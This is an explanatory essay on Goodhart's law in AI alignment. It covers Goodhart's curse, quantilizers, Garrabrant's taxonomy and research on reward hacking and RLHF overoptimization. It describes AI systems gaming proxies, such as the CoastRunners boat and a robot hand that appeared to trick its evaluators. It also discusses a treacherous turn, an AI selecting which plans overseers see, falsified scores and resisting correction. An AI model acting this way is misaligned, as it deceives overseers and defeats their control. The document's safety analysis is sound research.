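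As the AI learns, U gets closer to T, and errors of that kind disappear. But this learning doesn't bring T closer to V. If the designers defined T incorrectly, an AI that knows more will pursue the incorrect T more accurately.

In Yudkowsky's example, the designers try to specify human values by defining the AI's target, T, in terms of what human brains want. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people do and say as evidence about T, including being told that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and resolves all its uncertainty about T. Under the definition it received, the best possible outcome is giving everyone heroin, because that is what human brains want most. People shout at it to stop, but it learns nothing new about T from their objections. T was wrong from the beginning, but while the AI was uncertain about T, people's objections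 could still keep it from acting on the error.

Some researchers hoped that moral uncertainty would provide lasting protection, because an AI unsure of its target could avoid any action that might turn out to be terrible. Yudkowsky replies that the AI's uncertainty about its target is also a proxy, for the real gap between its goal and human values. The AI will sometimes be confident where the gap is large, and a wide search will tend to select those cases. Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't help much. If the AI can never get strong evidence about its target, it can't treat a person shouting "Stop!" as strong evidence either. An AI cautious enough never to underestimate the danger might never act, and its programmers would be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that looked safe.

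This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that uncertainty alone solves the problem. It shows that an AI can become unwilling to accept correction once it is no longer uncertain, even though its goal is still wrong. It doesn't show how likely a disastrous T is, because the heroin is part of the story's set-up. Hibbard's old complaint, that such an argument works against any definition, is also fair here. Every proposal needs a definition, the definition may contain an error, and strong optimization will find it. Without some idea of how large the error is, the argument applies equally to careful and careless proposals.

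The outcome also depends on what people do while the AI still accepts corrections. They could ask the young AI what it would do if brains turned out to want heroin most, and rewrite T after hearing the answer. Yudkowsky's scenario can happen only if they don't ask, or don't think of the right question.

### When does the curse apply?

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and he describes two cases that make them hard to state.

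Garrabrant gives a case in which two quantities are positively correlated and normally distributed, and people can observe only the proxy. Choosing the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the thing they want. *The Three Levels* has a version that is easy to calculate. Let U be V plus an error, where V and the error are independent and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, V then makes up half of any given U. Among a million such points, the highest U will be about 6.9, which means a V of about 3.4. The best V among the million would be about 4.9, so choosing the highest U misses the best point but still finds one far better than average. With more points, the overestimate would grow, but V would keep rising too. The statistical claim behind the curse is true here, but more optimization does no harm.

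The other case is the smile maximizer, which maximizes U by making tiny smiling faces but produces no V, because the faces bring no happiness. An AI that made people as happy as possible would still achieve fairly high U, since it would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, even if they were a minute fraction of the possible total. Yudkowsky takes this asymmetry as a hint about the missing condition. He suggests that U may have many separate peaks, with V's peak among them and the tallest somewhere else, though he calls this handwaving.

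*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* partly explains the difference between the two cases by separating three mechanisms. In the mildest, the highest U contains some lucky error, as in the calculation above. In the second, the correlation between U and V holds in most places but fails at the extreme. In Garrabrant's example, U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U except at 1,000, where V is 0. Taking the highest of ten random numbers gives a V of about 900 on average, but searching all the numbers for the highest U leads to 1,000. In the third mechanism, another agent with its own aims creates the misleading correlation, as when a programmer paid by the line writes a script to produce useless code. Garrabrant thought this last mechanism was the main one behind Goodhart's original law. He later replaced the post with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which calls the first two mechanisms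 regressional and extremal Goodhart.

Smith and Winkler's theorem is about options that get chosen because chance errors make them look better than they are. The smile case requires an extreme point where U and V diverge, and no theorem about noisy estimates guarantees that such a point exists. Yudkowsky's example of ten actions comes closest to connecting the two, because noise alone leads to harm in it, but he had to give the worst actions the noisiest estimates. There is some reason to expect this pattern in practice, since an AI's idea of human values will be least reliable for situations unlike any it has learned from, and most unfamiliar situations are probably worse for people than familiar ones. But these are claims about AI and the world, so they need evidence beyond the theorem.

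In a comment on the Arbital article, Mind (2017) suggested looking for this evidence in adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, carefully chosen changes that fool an image-recognition network. The changes work because a picture has a huge number of pixels to adjust, and Mind argued that an AI with a learned measure of human values could adjust the world in a similar way. With only two correlated numbers, there is nothing comparable to adjust. He also speculated that an agent with a friend's values instead of one's own would do less damage, because friends have learned similar concepts and only weigh them differently. If so, the danger comes more from how a machine represents what people care about than from small disagreements about how much each thing matters.

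### Does the curse rule out alignment?

Worley drew a much stronger conclusion than Yudkowsky had. He argued that two common ways of aligning an AI both optimize a measure. When engineers adjust an AI's program, they keep the changes that make it look better aligned. When an AI infers human values from behaviour, it picks the model that fits the behaviour best. Because both methods select for apparent alignment, Goodhart's curse should pull the AI away from what people value. He claimed that this happens "however weakly" one optimizes, and that such methods will reliably fail. He recommended designing conscious AI, so that people could also work on its understanding of the world and its values.

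Garrabrant's normal distributions show that the words "however weakly" are wrong as a general claim. A search for high U also usually finds options with a good deal of V, which doesn't fit Worley's description of the curse as a process that maximizes the divergence between measure and target. His alternative, reasoning with a conscious AI, seems to have the same problem, because people must still judge by what they can observe whether they have persuaded the AI, and they would keep the methods that seemed to work.

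David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the taxonomy, replied to an essay in which Worley had made much the same argument. Manheim usually had to persuade people to worry about over-optimization at all, but he thought Worley worried about it too much. He thought the problem was real but that designers could reduce it in several ways. They could apply less optimization pressure, have an AI act only when an action looked like an improvement on every one of a varied set of goals, or give it a narrow task and limit its side effects. Another reader pointed out that the curse also applies to buying apples at a grocery store, so the fact that it applies to a design doesn't show that the design will end in catastrophe.

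Worley's answers relied on a forecast that AI would improve too fast for people to notice and correct a deviation, and would become so powerful that any deviation would eventually matter. If he is right about both, small flaws are much more dangerous, but Goodhart's curse is not evidence for either prediction.

### Milder optimization

In 2017, Yudkowsky named **mild optimization** as the remedy, which means building an AI that does a task well without searching for the most extreme way to do it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had already proposed a precise version called a **quantilizer**. It starts with ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, ranks them by U, and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

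The random choice limits how far the AI can favour any single plan. If the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, no plan becomes more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the original collection. So if one ordinary plan in a million would be disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most one in ten thousand, even if U rates every disastrous plan at the very top. A maximizer has no such limit and would choose a top-rated disastrous plan every time it found one. In Yudkowsky's ten-action example, picking at random from the five highest estimates gives an expected value of about −1.5, compared with −17 for taking the highest and −5 for ignoring the estimates.

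Worley objected that mild optimization only weakens the bias and would need some finite limit on the deviation. Taylor's guarantee is a limit of that sort, but it depends on the plans the AI starts with. If one ordinary plan in a hundred would be disastrous, picking from the top 1% guarantees nothing. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a plan that people would almost never think of, which rules out much of what people would want a very capable AI to do. Yudkowsky added that a flawed definition of "mild" might have a loophole that allows a lot of optimization.

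## Which failures did the taxonomy of 2017 and 2018 separate?

The term "Goodhart's curse" covered both a mild disappointment and a disaster, which made it easy to give evidence for the first and conclude the second. On 30 December 2017 Garrabrant published *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which replaced his earlier post *Three Levels* and gave each failure its own name. *Goodhart Taxonomy* described four mechanisms instead of three, with a definition, a small model, a basketball example and a remedy for each.

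### The four types

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The proxy U is again modeled as the goal V plus noise, so when U is very high, V is usually lower. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but the best player at the time was only six foot three, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The optimizer's curse is also in this category.

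Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign type, and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. He advises choosing the option with the highest U anyway, because it still has the highest expected V, and finding a more closely correlated proxy if possible. Anyone who also wants an unbiased forecast can choose with one proxy and then estimate the V of the chosen option with a second proxy whose errors are independent. Machine-learning engineers do this when they set aside test data.

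**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the proxy U and the goal V are correlated but raising U does not raise V. In the model, V causes U, or a third factor causes both, and somebody raises U in a way that does not involve V. In this basketball example, height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and starts practising. This improves their game but does not make them taller.

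A reader of the post gave the example of a team that buys its players high-heeled shoes. Recruiting taller players instead would probably have improved the team. Garrabrant distinguishes the causal type from the others because the failure goes away if you choose things that already score high on the proxy instead of raising their scores yourself. He recommends choosing this way where possible, and otherwise using statistics to check that the proxy really causes the goal.

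Scott Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He wrote that most AI did not act in the kind of environment where causal errors would matter, and that they were easy to avoid where it did. He seems to have dismissed the problem too quickly. A program that alters the record of its own score raises the proxy (U) without affecting the true goal (V), which fits his definition well.

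**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a very high U takes you into conditions unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was eight foot eleven because of a pituitary disorder, and he would have struggled to play basketball because he needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant's remedy is to accept a U that is high but still within familiar conditions, and he mentions quantilizers as one way to do this.

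Garrabrant also gives the example of sugar, which humans evolved to like when it was scarce and now eat in harmful amounts. One reader objected that this is only extrapolation beyond the data. Garrabrant replied that it counts as Goodhart's law if the conditions are unfamiliar because the proxy, U, is large, and U is large because somebody optimized it.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second agent, whose goal W competes with your goal V for the same resources. If the agent knows that you select for the proxy U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W. Players who hope to join a professional team, for instance, might lie about their height. Garrabrant had little to offer against this type. One defense is to keep the proxy secret, but he doubted that this would work against a superintelligence. Another is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that no adversary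 has room to interfere. If you ask for the fastest possible route to Mars, a plan that first builds a hostile superintelligence may lose to one that simply builds a rocket. He stressed that this was not a good plan, only the best he had. The rocket might well accelerate too fast for its passengers to survive.

Garrabrant also files the **treacherous turn** under the adversarial type. This is Bostrom's name for an AI behaving well while it is weak, then turning on people once it is strong enough to win. V is serving human wishes permanently, U is serving them only during training, while the AI is too weak to seize control, and W is the AI's own aim for the universe. People who select AIs for good behaviour in training may therefore select one that will behave well only until it can seize control.

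This accurately describes how the selection would fail. But the model begins with an agent that already has the goal W and knows how people will judge it. It gives no reason to expect training to produce such an agent, so calling the treacherous turn a case of Goodhart's law does not make such a turn more likely.

### A collapse in numbers

Garrabrant illustrates the extremal type with a cloud of points in which U and V are correlated. He then removes every point outside a large circle, which represents the limits of what is possible. Suppose U and V each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5.

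1. For moderate values of U, the most likely V is 0.8 times U. At U = 3 it is 2.4, well inside the circle.
2. This line reaches the circle at about U = 3.9, where V is about 3.1.
3. Beyond that, V can be at most the square root of 25 − U². At U = 4.5 no point has a V above about 2.2.
4. At U = 5 the only point left has a V of 0.

Light optimization therefore improves both quantities, but further optimization undoes the improvement. Someone who had seen only points with U below 3 would have no evidence of this reversal.

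A random search needs many samples to reach the edge. Only about one point in 80,000 has a U above 3.9, and fewer than one in 100 million has a U above 4.5, because the circle excludes nearly all the points that would otherwise have such high values. A search that moved directly toward the edge would reach it much sooner.

The harm in this example is limited, however, even though the correlation fails completely. At the far edge V is 0, the average of the whole cloud, so the most extreme search does about as well as picking a point at random. The harm can be much greater when V and U are related differently. Suppose that V equals U minus U²/100. As long as U stays between 0 and 5, V and U never differ by more than 0.25, and hardly anyone would notice the second term. But V peaks at 25 when U is 50, returns to 0 when U is 100, and is −200 when U is 200. Both cases are extremal Goodhart, so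 you can't tell from the type how bad the outcome will be.

### What the 2018 paper added

Garrabrant and Manheim turned the post into a paper, which MIRI announced in March 2018 in *New paper*. They kept the four types and divided three of them further, and they last revised the paper in February 2019.

They describe two ways extremal failures can arise. In **model insufficiency**, people learn a simplified relationship that is nearly right for the cases they have seen, as with the formula above, and optimization leads to cases where the simplification matters. In a **change in regime**, the relationship is different at the extreme. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the range it was designed for. More careful fitting could in principle fix the first problem, but no one could detect the second from data on ordinary winds.

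The paper's main point about causal failures is that they don't require any ignorance. An engineer may understand perfectly how wind speed varies across a region and build many windmills in the best spot, but the windmills then slow the wind. The paper distinguishes three interventions, which the school can illustrate:

- *On a shared cause.* Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in exam technique, this difference shrinks and the two scores no longer predict each other so well. The pupils may still be better off, but more of the same training will achieve less.
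- *On an intermediary.* Understanding leads to correct answers, which lead to marks. If the tutoring program dictates the answers, the marks no longer depend on understanding.
- *On the measure itself.* Somebody changes the marks.

A footnote to the last case shows a difficulty with the whole scheme, which is that the same act can be classified differently depending on the point of view. Changing the marks is causal Goodhart if the teacher who does it is the person in charge, but the paper treats it as adversarial if the teacher works for somebody else who relies on the marks. The same ambiguity affects AI. A program that falsifies its scores is making a causal error if we regard it as the tool its developers use to pursue V, but it is an adversary if we regard it as an agent with its own aims.

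The paper adds more new structure to the adversarial type than to the others. It first separates agents who exploit someone else's upcoming choice from agents who respond to an incentive. It calls one pattern of exploitation **Campbell's law**, after the social scientist's warning that heavy use of an indicator corrupts both the indicator and what it monitors. In the model, the agent first selects for its own goal multiplied by an error, and the person in charge then selects for their goal plus the same error.

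Suppose that a head teacher chooses textbooks by how well pupils score after using them in a trial, and that a publisher wants schools to use books full of advertisements. The publisher has many drafts, all equally good at teaching, and half contain advertisements. In each half, some drafts happen to suit the test and score higher than they deserve, while the rest score lower, so advertisements are unrelated to scores. The publisher then submits only the high-scoring drafts with advertisements and the low-scoring drafts without them. Nobody has falsified the scores, but the head teacher, who picks the highest, always chooses a book with advertisements.

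The head teacher's test is as accurate for each book as it was before, and nobody falsified anything. But the publisher had to know where the test would go wrong. An AI that knew where its overseers' judgement was too generous could similarly choose which plans to show them.

The paper calls failures of incentives **cobra effects**, after a story (possibly a legend) in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The reward gives people a goal in addition to those they already have, which is to raise the authorities' measure, the number of dead cobras. They do this by changing something the authorities had treated as fixed, the number of cobras born. The paper also includes cases without such an intervention, in which an agent selects so hard for the measure that an ordinary regressional or extremal failure gets worse.

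The paper's claim that AI raises the stakes is strongest for extremal, causal and adversarial failures. A more powerful search goes further into the extremes, and a more powerful agent has more ways to interfere with a measure, so all three could get worse. In the simple regressional model, however, more power still finds more of the true goal, V. The paper does not estimate how much power any type of failure requires.

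Manheim was more worried about causal errors than Garrabrant had been. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, he argued that people should be able to avoid regressional and extremal failures by never letting a system optimize a fixed measure without limit and by getting an outside check before it moves into unfamiliar territory. He thought causal mistakes were harder to avoid. Working out what causes what in a complicated system takes a lot of computation and data, and even randomized trials can miss how several causes combine. He alluded to a Chinese campaign against birds that ate crops. The birds also ate other pests, so killing them had consequences that the planners had not considered.

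Manheim expected such errors to appear when people deployed AI widely, not when they tested it, because people running a test usually use their own understanding of causes to choose which actions are available. He also doubted that telling an AI to keep its impact small would help, because it would predict the impact with the same mistaken model it used to choose the action. A commenter replied that a well-designed AI would know about this danger and act conservatively where it was high. Manheim conceded that an AI might be able to recognize where it did not understand the causes and take extra care there. They still disagreed about whether an AI can tell when its causal model is unreliable, and neither had evidence on that.

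### Do the types arrive in order?

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, put the taxonomy into a wider account of agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent must work out how to build a more capable successor that will still serve its goals. Goodhart's law matters here because optimization enlarges small differences between what the agent wants and what it tells the successor to do.

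They claim that the four types tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, "roughly speaking", in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Regressional failure needs only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. Extremal failure may be invisible under weak optimization, because nothing has yet left the range where the correlation holds. Adversarial failure is even harder to observe early, because an adversary has an incentive to wait until the tests are over, and an adversary that comes from the system's own search will not exist until the search is powerful. They argue that a large enough space of possible programs is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies.

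If this is right, a record of success is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers could solve every problem that shows up in a weak system, conclude that the method works, and then meet a new kind of failure when they increase the optimization. Demski and Garrabrant therefore warn against thinking that solving some forms of Goodhart's law solves all of them. The same problem appears in the third step of the smile argument, in which a weak machine can get high readings only by pleasing people.

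But the order is a rule of thumb that no theorem or experiment supports, and it has obvious exceptions. A player can lie about his height to the first scout who asks. Carrying an umbrella to make it rain, their example of the causal type, involves hardly any optimization. After a fairly modest change of policy at the Bank of England, the banks began to compete within a couple of years. The order is more plausible for adversaries that a search produces than for those that already exist. The warning about testing also holds without a fixed order, since it requires only that some failures stay hidden until optimization is strong.

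The remedies become less dependable in the same order. Demski and Garrabrant recommend a Bayesian estimate for regressional failure, the kind of correction that Smith and Winkler proposed. Suppose the true values of the options have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each reading is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. Readings of 11 and −8 then almost certainly mean true values of 1 and 2. Someone who uses the Bayesian estimate would therefore choose the second option, which is better despite its lower reading.

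In realistic problems the calculation is often too large to do, and the true explanation may not be among those the agent considers. In the extremal case, Demski and Garrabrant share Yudkowsky's worry that a strong search will exploit any flaw in the agent's beliefs. They add that a human judge would have the same trouble, so an AI that judged values exactly as people do would not solve the problem. Quantilizers avoid the most extreme options, but one has no special reason to build a successor that also quantilizes.

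They also describe a failure that they cannot confidently classify. An AI that gets its reward from a button has a reason to seize the button. An AI that gets its goal from what people want may have a reason to give them a drug that makes them want only the drug. They suggest that this failure could be extremal, because such outcomes score far above ordinary ones, or causal, because the AI's action breaks the link between people's responses and their values. It might also be a fifth type, or "something all its own". The taxonomy's lack of a definite place for this example is awkward, because it closely fits the old worry about smiles and heroin.

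### Is regressional Goodhart really Goodhart?

In 2019 a critic on LessWrong raised three objections in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*. The most serious was that the regressional type doesn't belong in the taxonomy. If height predicts ability imperfectly but equally well at every height, then choosing people by height leaves it as good a measure as before. This fits neither Strathern's version of the law, in which a target stops being a good measure, nor Goodhart's, in which a regularity collapses. It illustrates only the obvious fact that nobody can optimize perfectly what they cannot measure perfectly. The critic preferred to reserve the name “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond that.

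The critic admits that, technically, selection usually lowers the correlation within the selected group. If U is V plus an independent error of the same size, U and V have a correlation of 0.71. Among the 1% of points with the highest U, the correlation is only about 0.30, because those points differ little in U and a lot in everything else. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship, and this drop might just meet that definition. But an extra point of U still brings half a point of V on average, as before, so nothing has collapsed for somebody who wants V, and the critic seems to be right.

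Another objection was that "adversarial" is too broad. The critic suggested separating incentives whose best possible outcome is wrong from those whose best outcome is good but which push the wrong way at some point before it. In an example of the second kind, a program learning to navigate a room kept losing points and rarely gained any, so it learned to walk straight out of bounds, which ended the attempt without a penalty. False reporting might deserve its own category, as when executives with bonuses for high earnings inflate the accounts.

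The remaining complaint was that the taxonomy defines some types by statistics and the adversarial type by agents, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap or that they cover every failure. The critic had largely given up on resolving it because they had concluded that no single formalism was likely to fit all the types.

Manheim replied in December 2019 that the paper already included the caveat that the adversarial type was less clear than the others. He pointed to *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), which divides failures among several agents into five kinds. In some, one agent hacks another or feeds it false inputs. In others, no agent is hostile, but the agents accidentally steer a system or fail to coordinate, for example when they use up a common resource. He mainly argued that every failure among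 several agents is also one that a single agent could suffer, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He added that he had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped. He mostly referred the critic to his other posts for the question of whether the regressional type is an example of Goodhart's law at all.

Later writers have kept the types but rearranged them. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) separates how a proxy fails from how somebody brings the failure about. Regressional and extremal failures come from how people design the proxy, while causal failures come either from an agent that tampers with its environment or from outside changes. Any of these can happen through an honest attempt to raise the proxy or through deliberate exploitation. This removes the mixture of statistics and agents that had bothered the critic. It also resolves the case of the teacher who changes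 the marks, since the mechanism is the same whoever the teacher works for. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, starts again from causal diagrams, hoping to produce a complete list.

The original four names are still the standard ones. LessWrong's entry on *Goodhart's law* uses them to explain why proxies break. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019) matches them to another scheme for sorting AI safety problems, in the hope that one remedy might work for a whole class of problems. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper also gave machine-learning researchers a source to cite for Goodhart's law besides a remark about British monetary policy.

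The taxonomy's more useful effect was that anyone using Garrabrant's terms had to say which failure they meant. Before it, a writer could move from the near-theorem that selection always produces some overestimate to the claim that strong optimization ruins what people care about. The regressional type is close to unavoidable and mostly harmless, while the other three can do serious damage but depend on the particular proxy, environment and agents involved.

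## How did machine-learning researchers take up the law, and what did they measure?

So far, most of the evidence that optimization breaks proxies has come from thought experiments and institutions. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to turn the worry into problems researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems. The six researchers, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, left superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and their usual example was an office-cleaning robot.

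### One cause of reward hacking among six

**Reward hacking** means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of it:

- The robot sees only part of the office. If its reward depends on how few messes it sees, it can close its eyes.
- Complicated programs have bugs, and some bugs give away reward.
- A reward for something abstract needs a trained network to recognize it, and carefully chosen inputs can fool such networks.
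- A measure can stop tracking success under strong optimization, as in Goodhart's law.
- A measure can feed on itself. An advertising program that prints popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still.
- Some physical device has to calculate the reward, and the system could tamper with it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates Goodhart's law with a designer who notices that a robot cleans more on days when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. The paper treats self-reinforcing measures as a special case of the law and the other four sources of reward hacking on its list as separate problems. Manheim and Garrabrant used the name more broadly two years later, in a sense that would cover most of the list.

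The paper says that designers of simple systems may never meet these problems, or may fix them without much harm, but that the problems will probably be worse in agents that are more complex and act over longer periods. It also acknowledges gaps in its proposed remedies. Capping the total reward, for instance, would discourage rare strategies with enormous rewards but would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. Most earlier work had been theoretical, so the authors asked for experiments. Four of the six later helped write the reports and studies described below.

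### The boat and the robot hand

The best-known case appeared within months. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

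The score was probably a decent measure of how well people raced, because people who play a racing game are usually trying to win, but the program had only the score to pursue. The boat is therefore a real example of a proxy that worked for human players and failed for a program that searched differently. The failure was easy to spot, since anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

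Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a method that used such feedback. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. The program builds a model of the reward that would best explain the person's choices, and trains itself to earn that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way without anyone having to define one. It needed about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

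The method still relied on a proxy. When one robot was trained to grasp an object, the proxy was a person's approval of what a camera showed. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth. OpenAI describes the robot as having tricked its evaluators, though the robot need not have known that evaluators existed. Training strengthened movements that people approved of, including some that looked like grasping only from the camera's angle.

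### Nine flawed rewards

These anecdotes don't show how often a flawed reward leads to trouble, or whether more capable systems make it worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine flawed rewards and tested them in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each flawed reward, or proxy, with a reward they treated as the true one. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others measured a different quantity that stood for the same idea, and one covered only part of the road.

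They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward. In five of the nine settings, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call this a **phase transition**.

Their main example has cars joining a highway from a side road. The true goal is to keep journeys short, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose ten cars slow from 100 to 80 kilometres an hour to let an eleventh in, and all eleven then drive at 80. If the eleventh car stops on the side road instead, the other ten stay at 100 and the average is about 91. Small networks learned to merge the car, but larger ones learned to stop it on the side road, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

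Someone who tested only the small networks would have concluded that the proxy worked. Demski and Garrabrant had warned in 2019 that some failures could stay hidden until optimization was strong, and some in this experiment did. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector in their main comparison did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

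Longer training also added pressure. In the Atari game, where larger networks did no harm, the researchers extended an agent's training on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

The researchers chose the flaws, so the figure of five in nine is not an estimate of how often real designers fail. It also depends on what they counted as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular, which the proxy did not take into account. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was based on the patient's costs, though many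 patients would happily accept that result.

They also checked whether the hacking was due to bad proxies. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation and hacking still occurred, so a good correlation in existing data does not rule out hacking. Still, the most highly correlated pairs showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated ones showed the most. The highway example, which best illustrates the sudden switch, was the only case tested with a negative correlation.

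In 2023, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation of how optimising a proxy reward can help at first and then do harm. Roughly, an agent can increase both the proxy and the true reward while it has room to move in the direction that most increases the proxy. When it reaches the boundary of what is possible, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary, which may lower the true reward.

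For example, suppose a pupil has 30 hours to prepare for a test. A unit of understanding takes two hours and a unit of exam technique takes one, and each adds a point to the score. If the pupil builds up both equally, the hours run out at 10 units of each, for a score of 20. After that, the pupil can only raise the score by replacing each unit of understanding with two units of technique. The highest possible score is 30, which the pupil reaches by spending all the hours on technique and none on understanding.

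### How developers train on human preferences

The robot hand learned from people's choices between clips, and the same idea later became the standard way to turn language models into useful assistants. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and one trained only on existing text is awkward to use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, improves it in roughly the following steps, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out formally:

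1. Developers collect good answers to a range of prompts and train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a second network, the **reward model**, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.
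4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The true goal V is what people want from an answer, and the proxy U is the reward model's score. The two can differ because people may choose an answer that only looks good, as they did with the robot hand, and because the reward model may predict their choices wrongly. The second problem tends to get worse during training, because the reward model learned from the original model's answers, and the trained model's answers increasingly differ from those.

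Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the original. They measure the distance by **KL divergence**. For each answer that the trained model gives, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and then averages over all its answers. If the trained model always gives an answer that the original gave one time in a hundred, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. (The unit is the nat, which just means that the logarithms are natural ones.)

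In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Nisan Stiennon found that a model's summaries got worse when this distance grew too large. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from people's comparisons of summaries. Some optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but as Pan and colleagues note, a model that over-optimized it produced summaries that people judged to be worse. This stage, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls, is now called **overoptimization**. Most later measurements of it did not use human judges.

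### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know how the true score changes throughout optimization, and how this depends on the proxy. Asking people to judge the outputs would have been too expensive. The differences between models can be small, so each measurement needs many judgements, and fitting a curve needs many measurements.

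The researchers used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and came from earlier work at OpenAI with human preferences. They treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The gold model compared about 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score. They set both scales so that the language model's average score before optimization was zero.

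They applied optimization pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, which changes the model itself. The other was **best-of-*n* sampling**, in which the original model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. This is the school that gives a test and keeps its highest scorers, and it has the advantage that anyone can work out the KL divergence exactly:

1. Rank every answer the model might give by its proxy score, and let *x* be the share of answers that rank below a particular one.
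2. The best of *n* is *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single random answer to come from that point in the ranking, because the other *n* − 1 must all rank lower.
3. The average logarithm of this factor, taken over the answers that win, is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. The largest search in the study took the best of 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, so multiplying the number of answers by sixty adds only about four nats.

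### Two curves with a peak

In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score well if they measured distance by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. With *a* and *b* as positive constants that they estimated from the data, the gold score was approximately

- *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and
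- *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants have different values for the two methods. In each formula, *a* describes the initial gain and *b* describes how quickly the gain wears off.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and its height is *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the peak is where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, and its height is *b* times that value of *d*.

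Suppose, for example, that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2 in a best-of-*n* search. The gold score peaks at 1.25 above its starting level when *d* = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero, the level of the original model, at *d* = 5, which is 25 nats, or the best of about 200 billion answers. With these invented numbers, someone who searched far too hard would lose some of the improvement but could hardly end up worse off than at the start.

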